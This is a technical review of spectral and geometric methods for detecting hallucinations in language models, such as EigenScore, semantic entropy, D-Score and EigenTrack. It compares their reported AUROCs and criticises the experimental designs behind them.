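EigenScore beat lexical similarity by 0.025 on average. Its lead was largest on SQuAD. It lost to both simpler scores on TriviaQA with the two LLaMA models, where most answers are one or two words long. Some of the lead comes from clipping, which also improved lexical similarity's results by 0.009 to 0.018 when Chen and colleagues combined them. Most of what EigenScore detects is therefore visible in the text of the ten answers. Other researchers have since re-tested it against simpler detectors.

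The labelling rule matters about as much as the choice of score. When Chen and colleagues raised the ROUGE-L threshold used to label answers from 0.3 to 0.7 for LLaMA-7B on CoQA, EigenScore's AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.835, and its lead over lexical similarity grew from 0.006 to 0.042.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the natural alternative to these scores, because it also measures disagreement among sampled answers but compares only their meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups' probabilities. Two answers belong to the same group if a separate language model classifies each as entailing the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. A discrete version replaces the probabilities with the share of answers in each group.

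*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of model and task, with ten answers per question. The method averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a probe trained on final hidden states.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect errors called confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes output KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The method is not meant to detect errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from its training data.

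Grouping by meaning can also go wrong. For a question about when BSkyB launched its digital service, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and predicted a confabulation, although both answers were right.

Chen and colleagues compared EigenScore with semantic entropy on CoQA and reported AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.798 for EigenScore and 0.667 to 0.717 for semantic entropy. However, they copied the semantic entropy figures from another paper instead of computing them on their own answers.

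### Effective-rank uncertainty

Wang and colleagues replaced the log-determinant with the effective rank. Their method can use hidden states from several layers for each answer, so m₁ answers and m₂ layers give a matrix with m₁ × m₂ columns. Unlike EigenScore, the effective rank of this matrix needs neither the regularization constant α nor a correction for length.

Wang and colleagues interpret the result as the effective number of distinct meanings among the answers. This interpretation is correct for identical vectors and for perpendicular vectors of equal length, but not for the vectors of paraphrases, which are similar but not identical. The table compares the three scores for three vectors of length 1, again without centring, assuming that semantic entropy groups the paraphrases correctly.

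| Three answers | EigenScore | Effective rank | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | −4.24 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Paraphrases, with a cosine of 0.9 between each pair | −1.19 | 2.18 | 0 |
| Two identical, one perpendicular to them | −2.07 | 1.97 | 0.64 |
| All perpendicular | 0.00 | 3.00 | 1.10 |

Both spectral scores indicate more uncertainty for three paraphrases than for two matching answers and one unrelated answer. This also happens with real answers. When asked for whom the Romans built the temple of Vesta, Mistral-7B answered either "Vesta" or "the goddess vesta", and the effective rank was 1.71. If the vectors for the two wordings are equally long, the singular values imply a cosine of only about 0.8 between them.

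In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1.0 and used only the middle layer. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat and Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. All scores used the same answers and ROUGE-L labels. The table gives the average AUROC over the four datasets.

| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy |
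|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7641 | 0.7623 | 0.7589 | 0.7588 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.7546 | 0.7517 | 0.7497 | 0.7474 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.7766 | 0.7710 | 0.7742 | 0.7747 |

Effective rank came first on all three models and in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. But it led EigenScore by at most 0.0056 and the better version of semantic entropy by at most 0.0052. The tables have no error bars, and changing the number of sampled answers moved the scores much more. With Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, effective rank's AUROC rose from 0.741 with ten answers to 0.776 with fifteen, then fell to 0.744 with twenty. The other scores on that dataset mostly rose and fell with it, so the differences between methods are steadier than this swing suggests. Still, leads of a few thousandths do not establish that one formula is better. The wide gap that Chen and colleagues reported between EigenScore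 and semantic entropy disappears when both use the same answers.

Effective rank's clearer advantage over semantic entropy is that it needs no second model to judge entailment. It took 9.5 seconds per question, almost all of it spent generating answers, compared with 11.7 seconds for semantic entropy. Unlike discrete semantic entropy, however, it needs access to hidden states.

### Why one answer may not be enough

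Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, but the effective rank of a single answer's hidden states at neighbouring layers barely predicted hallucination. This rank, averaged over all windows of three consecutive layers, was about 1.9 for nearly every answer, whether true or false.

Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. If h is the hidden state at some point in the answer and θ stands for the model's weights, the variance of h splits into two parts:

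Var(h) = E_θ[Var(h | θ)] + Var_θ(E[h | θ]).

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, the variation that comes from choosing tokens at random with the weights fixed. The second is epistemic uncertainty, the variation between sets of weights that all fit the training data, which reflects gaps in what the model has learned.

Wang and colleagues argue that aleatoric uncertainty is large because each random token changes the next hidden state and the layers amplify the change, while epistemic uncertainty is small because a large model's training data leave little freedom in its weights. Random choices would then hide missing knowledge in a single answer, but it would appear as disagreement across several answers. They call the argument heuristic because it depends on approximations and on a distribution over weights that a finished model does not have.

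Even if its assumptions hold, the argument has a gap, because all ten answers come from the same weights and their spread can estimate only the aleatoric term. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) shows that semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric uncertainty about meaning under one fixed model, and that the epistemic part requires averaging over other plausible weights. The same reasoning applies to the effective rank of sampled answers.

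Sampling can still detect missing knowledge. If the training data do not settle a question, the model may learn to spread its probability over several answers, and the gap in its knowledge then appears in the aleatoric term. Disagreement between answers cannot be measured with only one answer, which is a simpler explanation of the need for several than the one Wang and colleagues give.

### Disagreement expressed as rank

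If different answers have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the effective rank depends almost entirely on how often each answer occurs. An answer that occurs n times then contributes a singular value proportional to √n. If ten samples gave one answer six times, another three times and a third once, the effective rank would be 2.82.

An example from Wang and colleagues comes very close to this. When asked what became an official language of Canada in 1969, Llama-2-7B answered "french", "Quebec" or "constitution". The singular values were 60.3, 41.6 and 24.3, almost in the ratio √6 : √3 : 1, and the effective rank was 2.82. Here the hidden states added almost no information beyond a count of the answers.

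The choice of layer also made little difference. The average AUROC for ten answers varied by less than 0.01 within each model, whether Wang and colleagues used the middle layer, the last layer or five layers at once. Temperature mattered far more. With Mistral-7B, the average was 0.777 at a temperature of 1.0, but it fell to 0.677 at 0.1, where the model tends to repeat the same answer, and to 0.644 at 2.0, where even known answers can vary. The weights were the same throughout, so the score depends heavily on how the answers are sampled.

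A spectral score of this kind can be computed without the answering model's hidden states. In *Semantic Volume*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers from Llama-3.2-1B, converted each into a vector with a separate text-embedding model and scaled every vector to length 1. They then reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions and computed a log-determinant much like EigenScore's. On 5,000 TriviaQA questions, this score reached an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.733 for lexical similarity. The geometry of embeddings from a separate model can therefore add information to a count of meanings.

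Sampled answers can also disagree for reasons other than ignorance. Li and colleagues give the example "Who played Spiderman?", which has several correct answers because several actors have played the part. A model that knows them all may name a different one each time, and the high rank would then result from the question's ambiguity.

Sampled answers can also agree and be wrong. When asked what share of the world's population died in the Second World War, Mistral-7B answered "3%" every time, which matches the reference answer. When asked whom a man named Frick removed from the police force, it answered "the corrupt" every time, but the reference answer is anyone he suspected of being a republican. Both matrices have ten identical columns and an effective rank of 1.

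## Spectral scores computed from a single answer

Sampling several answers is slow. In one timing test with Llama-2-7B, EigenScore took about 98 seconds per question, while a score computed from the hidden states of one existing answer took under 3 seconds. Most single-answer detectors use the token matrix and are based on the assumption that a false statement spreads the hidden states of a text over more directions than a true one does.

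### The hidden score

The timing test comes from Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, who proposed the hidden score. They run a prompt and its response through a model together and compute, at one layer,

hidden score = (1/m) ln det(HᵀH) = (2/m) Σ ln σᵢ,

where H is the token matrix of the whole text and m is its number of tokens. They treat a higher score as a sign of hallucination. The model only reads the response, so Llama-2 can score an answer that GPT-4 wrote.

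The determinant is the product, over all tokens, of the squared distance from each token's hidden state to the subspace spanned by the earlier tokens' hidden states. The hidden score is the average logarithm of these squared distances.

Repetition therefore lowers the score, because a repeated token adds little new. Like any log-determinant, the score also rises with the length of the hidden-state vectors, by 0.19 if every vector grows by 10%. Long texts should tend to score lower even after dividing by m, because late tokens have more earlier hidden states to lie close to.

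Sriramanan and colleagues tested the score on 334 passages from FAVA-Annotation, a set of texts by language models in which people marked the errors. Half contained at least one error. The AUROC was between 0.571 and 0.584 for three models. On smaller subsets grouped by error type, the AUROC reached 0.805 for invented content but only 0.563 for subjective statements.

They also used 250 passages, each paired with a version into which GPT-3 had inserted errors. On these pairs, the hidden score's AUROC with Llama-2 was 0.514, while an entropy computed from the model's output probabilities reached 0.770. This is weaker evidence against the hidden score than it looks, because the score's average also includes the tokens of several long reference texts in the prompts. A few changed words can hardly shift such an average, although a different prompt can.

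### D-Score and its conflict directions

The D-Score is the number of singular values within a factor τ of the largest. Raimondi and colleagues expect it to rise when a text contradicts something the model has stored, because the hidden states would then represent both the claim and some evidence against it. They support this with a short proposition.

Let S be the part of the token matrix that represents the text's content, and let C be a conflict component that represents doubt, counter-evidence or missing support. The proposition makes three assumptions:

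- The singular directions of C are orthogonal to those of S.
- The largest singular value of C is no larger than that of S.
- At least q singular values of C are no smaller than σ₁(S)/τ.

Then the D-Score of S + C is at least q higher than the D-Score of S alone.

Under the first assumption, the singular values of S + C are those of S together with those of C. The largest is still σ₁(S), so the threshold σ₁(S)/τ does not change. Every direction of S that counted before still counts, and q directions of C now count too. If S has singular values 10 and 3, C has a single singular value of 4, and τ is 4, the threshold is 2.5 and the D-Score rises from 2 to 3.

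Orthogonality is a strong assumption. A singular direction of a token matrix combines a direction in the space of hidden states with a pattern of weights over the tokens, and the proof needs both to be orthogonal between S and C. Suppose the conflict arises at one token, such as a wrong year. C then has weight only on that token, so S must be zero there, and the token's hidden state would represent doubt about the year but not the year itself.

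If C is orthogonal to S only in the space of hidden states, the D-Score can fall. For example, suppose S again has singular values 10 and 3, and C has strength 10 and points in a new direction but has the same pattern over tokens as the strongest direction of S. C and that direction then combine into one singular value of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1. With τ = 4, the threshold rises to 3.5, which excludes the singular value of 3, so the D-Score falls from 2 to 1. This would happen if the tokens with the most content were also the most uncertain.

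Raimondi and colleagues call the assumption idealised and suggest that the separation may hold only statistically. The proposition shows one way conflict could raise the score, so the case for D-Score depends on the method's results.

### D-Score's results

The table gives AUROCs on FAVA-Annotation and on the news summaries in RAGTruth. The attention score, also from Sriramanan and colleagues, measures how strongly tokens attend to themselves. Vicuna-7B is a chat model.

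| Texts and score | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, perplexity | 0.532 | 0.540 | 0.532 |
| FAVA, hidden score | 0.584 | 0.582 | 0.571 |
| FAVA, D-Score | 0.629 | 0.639 | 0.670 |
| FAVA, attention score | 0.723 | 0.717 | 0.682 |
| RAGTruth, hidden score | 0.541 | 0.519 | 0.550 |
| RAGTruth, D-Score | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.615 |

D-Score beat the hidden score in every comparison. Raimondi and colleagues report that it also beat every other method they list, but they omit the attention score, which outperformed D-Score on FAVA with all three models.

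Both groups report the best layer for each model, chosen after seeing the results, which inflates the AUROC of any score, even a useless one. On 334 balanced passages, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the best of 32 independent attempts would average about 0.565. The real advantage is smaller because neighbouring layers give similar scores. Even so, the hidden score's results on FAVA are not far above this level, while D-Score's are well above it. On RAGTruth, where the same calculation gives about 0.555, D-Score's 0.573 with Llama-2-7B is a weak result. Raimondi and colleagues recommend fixing the layer in advance in practice. For Llama-3-8B on FAVA, they report similar AUROCs across a broad range of layers and values of τ, so the score there doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

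Some of the baselines are unreliable. Perplexity and two entropy scores have exactly the same AUROC, accuracy and detection rate for Llama-2-7B as for Llama-3-8B, which is very unlikely for two different models. The duplicated figures already appear in *LLM-Check*. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, the hidden score and D-Score evidently had different test sets. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the hidden score detected 18 of 221 hallucinated summaries (8.14%), and D-Score detected 29 of 241 (12.03%).

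Raimondi and colleagues also tested whether D-Score works better on hallucinations that the model can detect. They asked each model whether a passage contained a hallucination and removed the hallucinated passages that it failed to flag. The AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.639 to 0.655 for Vicuna-7B, but stayed at 0.63 for Llama-2-7B. Only 118 passages remained for Llama-3-8B, so its gain, the largest of the three, is about the size of the standard error (about 0.05).

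The most serious gap is that the experiments did not control for text length, even though a text of T tokens cannot have a D-Score above T. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest calibrating the score separately for texts of different lengths.

### How one token sets the threshold

D-Score compares every singular value with the largest, σ₁, which the first token can determine almost alone. In Llama-2-7B, nearly every layer that Raimondi and colleagues could choose contains massive activations. In those layers, σ₁ is close to the norm of the first token's hidden state, as the rank-one bound implies.

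Massive activations hardly vary from text to text, so that length hardly varies either. In these layers, D-Score therefore counts the singular values above a nearly constant threshold. Raimondi and colleagues point out that multiplying the whole matrix by a constant leaves the score unchanged, but if only the hidden states of tokens after the first grow longer, more singular values pass the threshold.

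A fixed threshold also makes the score more sensitive to text length. Suppose the first token's hidden state has norm 100 and is perpendicular to all the others, which have norm 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with one another. The table shows how the singular values and the D-Score change as the text doubles in length, with τ = 10.

| Other tokens | Two largest singular values | Ratio | D-Score | D-Score without the first token |
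|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 and 7.8 | 12.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 100 and 11.0 | 9.1 | 2 | 1 |

The second singular value grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, while the first stays the same. Without the oversized token, the strong directions would grow together and their ratios would stay about the same. Real spectra fall more gradually than this one, so the count should rise slowly with length rather than jump.

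The hidden score hardly depends on the first token. Making one hidden state f times longer multiplies the determinant by f², which adds (2 ln f)/m to the score. For f = 1,000 and a text of m = 100 tokens, this adds 0.14, the same as making every hidden state 7% longer.

None of this proves that D-Score's results come from length or from massive activations. A simple check would be to drop the first token, or scale every hidden state to the same norm, and see whether the AUROC falls. Raimondi and colleagues list normalised matrices as future work.

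### EigenTrack

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) tracks the spectrum while the model writes. At each step, the researchers take the N most recent tokens and join each token's hidden states from several layers into one vector. They compute the eigenvalues λᵢ = σᵢ²/N of this window and derive 22 features from them, including the largest eigenvalues, ratios such as λ₁/λ₂, the spectral entropy and the distance from a spectrum of pure noise. A small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, classifies the sequence of features. The researchers train this network on labelled examples, so EigenTrack is a probe that uses spectral features.

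The Marchenko–Pastur law supplies the noise spectrum. If N vectors have d independent random entries with mean 0 and variance s², their non-zero eigenvalues lie approximately between

s²(1 − √q)² and s²(1 + √q)², where q = d/N.

For a window of 50 tokens and one layer of 4,096 entries, q is 82, and the eigenvalues of noise lie between 65 and 101 times s², so its 50 directions have similar strength. An eigenvalue far above this range indicates structure that many tokens share. Ettori and colleagues expect this structure to weaken during hallucination, so that the spectrum moves closer to that of noise.

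They argue that the baseline suits language models because normalisation inside each layer leaves hidden states centred and only weakly correlated. Hidden states in the residual stream don't fit this description well, because they share a common direction even across unrelated texts. Their distance from the noise spectrum can still be a useful feature, but it also reflects the strength of that common direction. One advantage of the window is that it excludes the first token once the window lies within the response.

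The table gives the AUROCs for the text-only models with the best type of recurrent network. The last two columns show the best and worst results from any three features.

| Model | All features | Best three | Worst three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 1B | 0.842 | 0.774 | 0.644 |
| LLaMa 3B | 0.861 | 0.779 | 0.662 |
| LLaMa 7B | 0.894 | 0.789 | 0.698 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.824 | 0.780 | 0.649 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.931 | 0.813 | 0.726 |
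| Mistral 7B | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.687 |

These are much higher than D-Score's results, but the task is different. For each passage from the HaluEval benchmark, Ettori and colleagues asked the model the original question and an unrelated question that another model had written. They treated answers to the first as factual and answers to the second as hallucinated, with a larger model checking the answers. A classifier can do well on this test by recognising that a question doesn't fit its passage, without detecting that an answer is false. Ettori and colleagues also didn't compare the 22 features with an ordinary probe trained on the hidden states, so it is unclear whether the features keep more of the useful information than a simpler summary would.

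### Larger eigenvalues and a flatter spectrum

Ettori and colleagues describe the spectra of hallucinated answers in two ways that seem to conflict. They report larger sums of leading eigenvalues, which they interpret as variance concentrating in a few directions, but they also report flatter spectra with higher entropy. In a later thesis, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, Ettori (2026) treats dominant eigenvalues and a flat spectrum as opposites.

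Both measurements can be right, because entropy, unlike a sum of eigenvalues, does not depend on scale. Suppose a factual answer has eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, and a hallucinated answer has 10, 5 and 5. The hallucinated answer has more variance in every direction, but that variance is less concentrated. The leading eigenvalue's share of the total falls from 80% to 50%, and the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.04.

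The median eigenvalue was also higher for hallucinated answers, which supports this explanation. If both the leading and median eigenvalues rise, the hidden states probably have more energy overall. These increases don't show that variance is concentrated in a few directions, because concentration depends on each direction's share of the total variance.

Leading eigenvalues appear in EigenTrack's most informative sets of three features, so its classifier may rely partly on the length of the hidden-state vectors. A score that used only each eigenvalue's share of their total would miss that signal. EigenTrack also doesn't centre its windows, so a stronger direction common to the tokens would raise the leading eigenvalue even if the tokens varied no more than before.

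### Local intrinsic dimension

Another way to measure spread is by how close an answer's hidden state is to those of other answers. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) take the last token's hidden state from one answer and find its nearest neighbours among those from answers to other questions. The method needs only one answer per question and no labels, but it requires a set of reference answers.

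Dimension determines how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number on a line, quadruples it in a plane and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. If Qⱼ is the distance to the jth nearest neighbour and T is the number of neighbours, the estimate is

local dimension = 1 / [(1/(T − 1)) Σ ln(Q_T/Qⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the first T − 1 neighbours. When most neighbours are nearly as far away as the last one, the logarithms are small and the dimension is high. An average logarithm of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10. Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbours and added a correction for uneven density.

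They expected true answers to have a lower dimension because such answers resemble natural human text, while a hallucinated answer mixes a human prompt with the model's own distribution. With 1,000 answers per group, the average estimated dimension was 8.7 for true answers and 12.0 for false ones on TriviaQA, and 14.0 and 16.1 on CoQA. The absolute values mean little because they ranged from about 6 to 30 depending on the number of neighbours and reference answers.

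Over four question sets, the score averaged an AUROC of 0.746 with Llama-2-7B and 0.764 with Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.694 and 0.736 for semantic entropy. Taking the neighbours from a different question set usually reduced performance only slightly. Yin and colleagues chose the layer without using labels, by taking the one immediately after the layer with the highest total dimension.

The result did not replicate well in a later test. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same score and layer rule to five question sets. The average AUROC was 0.530 with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.558 with Mistral-7B-Instruct. On TriviaQA, it was 0.50 with both models.

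The later test was run under different conditions. Yin and colleagues labelled answers by ROUGE-L, while the later test checked for an exact match and, if there was none, had a language model judge the answer. The LLaMA model also tended to keep writing after it had answered, up to the 30-token limit, so its last token often belonged to irrelevant text. This hurt other detectors too, including semantic entropy, which averaged only 0.531. But local dimension also did poorly on Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence, while EigenScore reached 0.714 on that model.

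### Intrinsic dimension as a guide to layers

Wang, Cao and colleagues made better use of intrinsic dimension by using it to choose the layer for a trained probe. They estimate the dimension of the whole dataset matrix at each layer with the same two-neighbour method that Chan and colleagues applied to damaged text. The dimension typically peaks once in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the output. They suggest that the first peak reflects the meaning of the text and the second its wording.

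The FEPoID rule takes the layer at the first effective peak in dimension. It skips a peak if, over the next seven layers, the dimension starts rising steadily to a higher value. The table gives the average AUROC of the resulting probe over the five question sets. The RankMe rule takes the layer with the highest RankMe, which is the effective rank of the dataset matrix.

| Rule for choosing the layer | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
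|---|---|---|
| Highest effective rank (RankMe) | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.7250 | 0.8457 |
| FEPoID | 0.7253 | 0.8531 |

The layer with the highest effective rank was therefore not the best one for detecting hallucination. FEPoID's lead over validation loss, which requires training a probe at every layer, is small on these question sets. The lead is larger on two sets of summaries, where FEPoID averages 0.608 against 0.591 with LLaMA and 0.771 against 0.712 with Mistral.

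In a second experiment, the researchers used the last token of the response's first sentence, before any irrelevant continuation, instead of the last token of the whole response. The probes improved markedly, but the intrinsic dimension at the selected layers hardly changed. The ratio of the variance between correct and hallucinated answers to the variance within each group did change, rising from 0.0013 to 0.0185 for LLaMA on TriviaQA. Even at the higher value, the variance between groups is less than 2% of the variance within them, so a measure of overall dimension can easily miss it.

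### Attention maps

The attention score applies a log-determinant to attention maps instead of hidden states. An attention map is a square table in which each row holds the weights one token gives to itself and to earlier tokens. The table is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and the score is their average logarithm. Classifiers trained on these maps do much better. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) uses eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix derived from the attention between tokens. It reports an AUROC of about 0.87 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 0.57 for the attention score. But the spectrum may not be essential. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), features of attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention,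 did slightly better than the Laplacian eigenvalues with Llama-3.2-3B, for example 0.845 against 0.825 on GSM8K. Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, show why sinks matter so much. If all n tokens attend only to the first, the largest singular value is √n and the rest are zero, so one token again dominates the spectrum. They correct for this by weighting each token by the attention it receives. In an uncertainty score that also uses token probabilities, the corrected spectrum averaged 0.507 on two summarisation sets, compared with 0.417 for the log-determinant and 0.410 for the Laplacian. On this scale, 0 means rejecting answers at random and 1 means rejecting them perfectly.

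### The predicted direction of the effect

Most of these detectors associate hallucination with more spread, but they define spread differently.

| Score | What it uses | Predicted sign of hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | All tokens of the prompt and response | More volume per token |
| D-Score | All tokens of the text | More strong directions |
| EigenTrack | The most recent tokens | A flatter spectrum, closer to noise |
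| Local intrinsic dimension | The last token and its neighbours | A higher dimension |
| Attention score | Attention maps | Stronger attention of tokens to themselves |

Researchers disagree about whether strong or weak self-attention suggests hallucination. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same attention score but treats weak self-attention as the possible sign. A threshold tuned on labelled data can flag either high or low scores, so a good result doesn't necessarily support the theory behind a score.

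In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested the directions by changing one property of a text at a time. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions about multiplication, the years of historical events and how often a word occurs in a list, each with a numeric answer supplied. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for the most severe version of each change, with the three subjects pooled and the best layer chosen for each entry. Matrix entropy is the entropy of the squared singular values after they are normalized to sum to one.

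| Change to the response | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repetition with contradictory numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Response cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means the hidden score separated the contradictory responses almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Text length and repetition may explain this. Repeating a response adds tokens that resemble earlier ones, which lowers a per-token average such as the hidden score but can raise the entropy of the whole matrix. Cutting a response short has the opposite effect on both. D-Score, which also doesn't divide by the number of tokens, would probably behave like matrix entropy.

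Factual errors gave the weakest results. The hidden score reached 0.92 for multiplication, but only 0.69 for history, 0.53 for counting, and 0.57 when the subjects were pooled. Yeats and colleagues found that the score differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

They removed most of this variation by comparing each response with six copies in which the number was 1, 2 or 5 higher or lower. They subtracted the copies' average score from the original's and divided by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. For the smallest errors, the pooled AUROC of the hidden score rose from 0.56 to 0.96, and matrix entropy also reached 0.96. In these templates, a correct number gives a less spread-out token matrix than a nearby wrong one, which is the pattern the detectors rely on, but the difference is too small to find without copies that hold the rest of the text fixed.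 The comparison takes six extra passes through the model and requires knowing which tokens contain the answer. Yeats and colleagues did not test whether the model's output probabilities for the seven numbers would identify the correct one equally well.

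## Locating the hallucination signal with labelled examples

A spectral score assumes that hallucination changes the hidden states in a particular way. With labelled examples, researchers can measure the change by comparing where the hidden states of hallucinated and non-hallucinated examples lie, how widely each group spreads, and how many directions a classifier needs to separate them.

### The mean shift

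Lee and colleagues recorded last-token hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as the models read correct and hallucinated answers from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. They define the mean shift δ as the average hidden state for hallucinated examples minus the average for correct ones.

They then trained classifiers on different parts of the hidden states. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Regularisation penalises large weights, which stops a classifier from fitting noise in thousands of directions.

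| What the classifier could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The mean-shift direction only | 0.834 |
| The mean-shift direction and four others | 0.891 |
| All directions, without regularisation | 0.928 |
| All directions, with regularisation | 0.952 |
| All directions except the mean shift | 0.499 |

One direction out of about 4,000 therefore gives most of the achievable performance, but it puts about 17% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5% for the regularised classifier.

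Simple algebra guarantees the chance-level score in the last row, so that score is not evidence that the signal lies along a single direction. Logistic regression adjusts its weights until the prediction errors no longer correlate with any entry of the hidden state. Once δ is removed, the two groups have the same average hidden state in the training data, so a constant prediction already meets this condition. The classifier therefore learns weights of zero and scores at chance, however many directions were useful before.

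An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose the two groups differ by 1.4 along x and not at all along y, and both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The AUROC of x alone is 0.84. If x and y also have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, a classifier can use y to predict part of the noise in x and subtract it. The score x − 0.8y has a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group, and its AUROC is 0.95. If we remove x, the AUROC falls to 0.5 because y alone does not separate the groups. These values are close to the published 0.834, 0.952 and 0.499, even though y raises the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.95 in this example.

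Lee and colleagues estimated how much this kind of noise cancellation matters. Linear discriminant analysis computes the ideal weights as Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the within-group covariance. A few thousand examples are too few to estimate Σ reliably in 4,000 dimensions, so they shrank the estimate towards a simpler matrix. The resulting weights scored 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

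Better evidence against a difference in spread comes from a small neural network trained on the same hidden states. Unlike logistic regression, it can draw curved boundaries, so it could have used a difference in spread, but its AUROC was within 0.002 of the regularised classifier's in all nine combinations. Text length doesn't explain the results either, because length alone gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61.

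### A direction with little variance

The mean-shift direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance. The group averages lie 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations apart along this direction. At a typical separation of 1.5, the shift produces about 36% of the variance along the direction, and the rest is variation within the groups. The shift therefore accounts for at most about 1% of the total variance.

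Rank measures barely respond to such a shift because it adds little to the total variance. For example, suppose hidden states have four coordinates with variances of 50, 30, 15 and 1 in both groups, and the group averages differ by 2 along the last coordinate. A probe that uses only this coordinate has an AUROC of 0.92. When we pool two equally large groups, the coordinate's variance rises from 1 to 2, but this is still only about 2% of the total variance.

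| Measure | Correct only | Hallucinated only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.92 |
| Participation ratio | 2.54 | 2.54 | 2.59 |
| Stable rank | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.94 |

The two groups give identical values, and pooling them changes each measure by only 1% to 3%.

In real hidden states, the directions of greatest variance carry some of the hallucination signal, but variance is a poor guide to where that signal lies. On TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.795 with the five directions of greatest variance and 0.926 with five directions chosen using labels. It took 100 of the high-variance directions to match the second result.

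### How many directions are useful

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted the useful directions in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The models read paired answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The researchers chose directions by partial least squares, which finds directions along which hidden states vary together with the label. With two groups, the first such direction is the mean shift.

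Detection worked best with 2 to 8 directions for every model. GPT-2's AUROC rose from 0.718 with one direction to 0.758 with three, then fell to 0.621 with 32. The decline was much smaller for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, whose AUROC fell from 0.951 with two directions to 0.939 with 32.

This count depends on the amount of training data, because each additional direction makes it easier for the classifier to fit noise. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a classifier limited to three directions beat one that used the whole hidden state when there were 200 or fewer labelled examples, but did worse when there were 500 or more. On GPT-2, a regularised probe on all directions also reached 0.80, above the model's best result from partial least squares. Two to eight dimensions is therefore the number a classifier can use with roughly a thousand examples, and the other directions may contain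 weaker information.

Cho and colleagues computed the average positions of correct and incorrect answers within the chosen subspace, then classified each new answer by which average was closer. This simple rule performed about as well as a trained linear probe in nine models. It also needed few labels. In GPT-2, 25 examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the value with all the data. Using two or three centres per group instead of one made the results slightly worse.

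Cho and colleagues also tried classifiers that take the shape of each group into account, and these did no better. They conclude that the groups differ in their means and not in their covariances. The conclusion is sound within the subspace, but partial least squares selects directions in which the group means differ. It could have discarded, before the classifiers could use it, a direction in which hallucinated answers differ only by being more spread out.

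Features computed without labels did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.62. Local intrinsic dimension scored 0.51 to 0.58. The hidden score reached at most 0.53 on GPT-2-Large, even after the researchers reversed its sign. Distance to the two averages reached 0.79 on the same model and data.

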